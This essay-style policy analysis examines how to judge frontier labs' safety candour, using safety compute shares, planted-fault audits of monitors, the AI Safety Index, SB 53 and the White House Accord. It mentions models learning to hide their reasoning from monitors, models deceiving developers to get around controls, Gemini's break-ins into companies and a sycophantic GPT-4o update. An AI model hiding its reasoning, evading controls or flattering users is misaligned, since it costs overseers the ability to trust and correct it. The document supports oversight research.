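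### Near misses, dissent and departures

Whether a lab discloses its near misses is a fair test of candour, because a near miss is easier to admit than a disaster. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done some of this training on models it had already released. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less reliable. Outsiders would probably never have noticed, so the disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, though less than it would if the mistake had turned out to be harmful.

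The important fact about dissent is what happens when a safety team objects. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade AI companies for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. If executives have never overruled their safety group, they may always take its advice, or the group may have stopped giving advice they don't want. A count of the group's objections, with the outcome of each, would help distinguish these two cases.

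Written protection for critics isn't enough. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticising the company.

Departures have become harder to interpret at Anthropic since it went public in November, because employees who can sell valuable shares may leave for reasons unrelated to safety. It would be more worrying if safety researchers left at a much higher rate than other staff with similar shareholdings, or if the lab didn't fill their posts.

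### Safety compute that grows while its share falls

Suppose a lab's computing power grows from 100 units to 400 in a year, while the share it uses for safety falls from 5% to 3%. The computing power used for safety still rises, from 5 units to 12.

The lab can say that it gives safety 2.4 times as much computing power as before, up from 5 units to 12. A critic can answer that everything else gets 4.1 times as much as before, and that safety received only 7 of the 300 new units, or 2.3%. Safety would have needed 20 units in total to keep its 5% share.

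Who has the better case depends partly on how safety research uses computing power. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the half of a lab's usual safety learning that needs dedicated computing power grows with the square root of the safety share. When the share falls from 5% to 3%, the speed of learning changes by a factor of

$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{3/5} \approx 0.89,$$

so the lab learns 11% more slowly. But the model ignores the lab's total computing power, which Gan lists among its limits. If the square root applies to the absolute amount instead, the factor is

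$$0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{12/5} \approx 1.27,$$

and the lab learns 27% faster. The critic still has a reply. In the same model, four times the computing power makes capability research twice as fast if its share stays the same. For each step in capability, the lab would then have gained about 36% less safety knowledge than before, even on the assumption that favours it.

This arithmetic can suggest whether safety kept up with capability, but it can't explain why the lab chose 12 units. The fact that would settle this is what the safety researchers asked for and why they got what they got:

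- If they asked for 20, and executives agreed that the work mattered but gave the other 8 to a product, the lab was expanding.
- If nobody asked what the larger models would need, because last year's tests had gone well, the lab was complacent.
- If they asked for 12 and got it, and an outside reviewer found no important work undone, the lab was reinvesting, and the lower share did no obvious harm.

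The accounts of OpenAI's 20% pledge are valuable because they describe requests for compute and refusals as well as a total. Even a complete record could mislead, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

### Safety work that a lab would do anyway

The 12 units may not all be extra safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous, but also easier to sell. If 7 of the 12 units went to this kind of training, and the lab hadn't counted it as safety work the year before, its dedicated safety compute is still 5 units.

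Leaving out everything that helps the business would be too strict, because almost any safety work could count as commercial. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early precautions can put a lab ahead of future regulation. A better test is whether the lab would have paid for the work even if the work did nothing to reduce the danger. Often nobody can tell, so a lab should report mixed work on a separate line. Readers would then know that the true figure lies between 5 and 12.

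A higher safety share doesn't rule out a stronger capability push, since labs in Gan's model race harder when every lab has to spend more on safety. An outsider should therefore look at both shares.

### Incidents that nobody detects

A lab can report fewer incidents because it has fewer or because it detects a smaller share of them. Suppose it has 20 incidents one year, detects half and reports those 10. The next year it has 30, but its monitoring has weakened and it detects only a fifth, so it reports 6.

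An auditor could test a lab's monitoring by planting faults. If the auditor secretly makes 50 test agents break a rule and the lab's monitors catch 10 of them, the detection rate is about 20%. If the monitors also report six real incidents, that rate suggests about 30 occurred. Real misbehaviour is probably harder to spot than the planted kind, which would make this estimate too low, but a falling detection rate would still be a direct sign of carelessness.

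The delay between an incident and a lab's report of it depends on both the lab's vigilance in noticing the incident and its candour in disclosing it. Gemini's break-ins happened in May 2026 and Google reported them in September, but that four-month gap doesn't show whether Google was slow to notice them or slow to admit them.

### Claims that nobody can check

The Future of Life Institute asked companies which emergency measures they had in place. The Chinese lab Z.ai ticked every box, including a tested ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but earned a D- overall. OpenAI ticked none, but described how, in 2025, it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. OpenAI's answer is better evidence because millions of users could have contradicted it.

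Google DeepMind said in the same survey that it had implemented every safeguard its framework required. That may have been true, but Gemini broke into three companies around the same time, so either the safeguards failed or the framework didn't require the right ones.

A promise to admit outside evaluators can also mean little in practice. OpenAI has now announced its arrangement, which Zvi cautiously describes in *AI #197* as "at least some form of embedded evaluators." Its value will depend on which records the evaluators can see and whether they may publish a disagreement.

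### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the broadest public comparison of labs' safety practices. The latest edition, Summer 2026, was published in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, news reports and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

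| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
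| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which here means being ready to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally.

The three labs with the most capable models have the three highest scores. This gives only limited support to the reinvestment claim, because those labs are also rich and have published a great deal, and the Index relies mainly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A secretive lab with good safeguards would therefore score badly. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, which lets users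 download and modify its models, told AFP that the method doesn't suit its approach.

Changes between editions might be better evidence of a lead's effect, but small changes could be noise. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators in that time. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins and paused training, so the next edition should be more useful for judging how labs behave under pressure.

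### System cards, state laws and the White House Accord

Labs usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the results. An outsider can compare successive cards to see whether a lab drops a test, replaces an easy one with a harder one, or gives outside testers less access. But the lab writes the card, and may leave out how many days the tests took, which requests for more time it refused, or whether the launch date was already fixed.

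California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary disclosures mandatory. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

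These duties make some empty promises riskier, because a lab can break the law by ignoring its own framework. But they also give labs a reason to write vague frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in under seven minutes at its current annualised revenue, so being caught would probably hurt a lab more than the fine.

SB 53 also requires a lab to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify, so labs may not have to report many of the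 near misses that would best show how vigilant they are. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders won't be able to compare labs.

The federal government may add its own system. In October 2026, its new Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

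Illinois's SB 315 will add independent audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether a lab followed its framework, a lab with an undemanding framework will pass easily. We would learn much more about complacency if auditors could also test the lab's monitoring and read the objections its staff raised.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In it, each company agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

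Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings. It also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, if audits make safety research more productive, labs respond by moving faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Signing the accord gives outsiders only weak evidence that a lab is careful, because a complacent lab could sign just as readily. A published account of an auditor's objection and the lab's response would be much stronger evidence.

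### Missing figures

No frontier lab publishes audited figures for safety spending, so nobody can say whether a lead increases that spending. Anthropic's stock market listing won't solve this, because the audited accounts that listed companies must publish don't have to separate safety research from other research. Staff numbers are a poor substitute, because a safety team can grow while its share of the lab's computing power shrinks.

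An auditor could collect most of what is missing every quarter:

- the computing power that went to safety, capability research, products and mixed work
- what the safety teams requested, what they received, and the reasons for any refusal
- when testing began and ended, and when the lab set the launch date
- the share of planted faults that the lab's monitors caught
- how far ahead or behind the lab believed it was, including unreleased models

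The software that assigns chips to jobs already records who uses them, so the auditor could check the first item against those records. Labs would have good reason to keep some of these numbers secret, since rivals could use them to infer a lab's plans. Publishing percentages six months late would reduce that problem and still give researchers enough data.

### A comparison over time

With those records, researchers could compare each lab with itself as its lead changes, as Rose did with airline profits. They would learn most from changes that the lab didn't cause, such as a rival's unexpected release.

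Suppose such a release cuts Lab A's lead from four months to one but hardly changes the position of Lab B, which was already far behind. Between one major model and the next, testing falls from 40 days to 25 at Lab A and from 30 to 27 at Lab B. The three-day fall at Lab B reflects whatever affected both labs, such as faster tools. Testing at Lab A fell by 12 days more than that, so a first estimate is that each month of lead had added four days of testing.

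With more labs and more quarters, the same idea becomes an equation:

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_t + \beta L_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \text{error}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is a measure of safety at lab $i$ in quarter $t$, and $L_{it}$ is the lab's lead at the start of that quarter. $a_i$ covers a lab's lasting habits, $b_t$ covers events that affect every lab equally, and $X_{it}$ covers measurable differences such as revenue. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates how much an extra month of lead changes the safety measure.

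Researchers should estimate the effect of a lead separately for several measures. If a lead funds safety, the lab's testing and the compute it reserves for safety should increase as the lead grows. If a lead breeds complacency, the share of planted faults the lab catches should fall as the lead grows. If the lab uses its lead to expand, most of the extra compute should go to products and capability research, and the share of planted faults it catches may not change. More than one of these could be true of the same lab.

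Several things could distort the result:

- **Reverse causation.** A lab may be ahead because it cut its testing, which would make leads look harmful to safety. Surprise releases by rivals reduce this problem, but a careful lab that releases late may also be easier to surprise.
- **More dangerous models.** The leader usually has the most dangerous model and may test it longer for that reason alone. Researchers could compare what each lab did when it first reached the same capability, although the follower would have learned from the leader's experience.
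- **Money.** A lead tends to bring in revenue, which can pay for safety work without any help from the lead. Google in 2026, with plenty of money and no lead, would be a useful comparison.
- **Outside pressure.** New laws, government orders and scandals may affect the leader more than other labs, so $b_t$ would not fully remove them.
- **Hidden leads.** A lab acts on the lead it believes it has, which can differ from its lead on a public index.

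The small number of labs is an even bigger obstacle. Three labs over three years would provide only 36 quarterly observations, and events such as the break-ins of 2026 affect several labs at once. Most of the leads would also last only a few months, so a study could miss complacency that takes years to develop. At NASA, more than four years passed between the first damaged O-ring and the Challenger launch.
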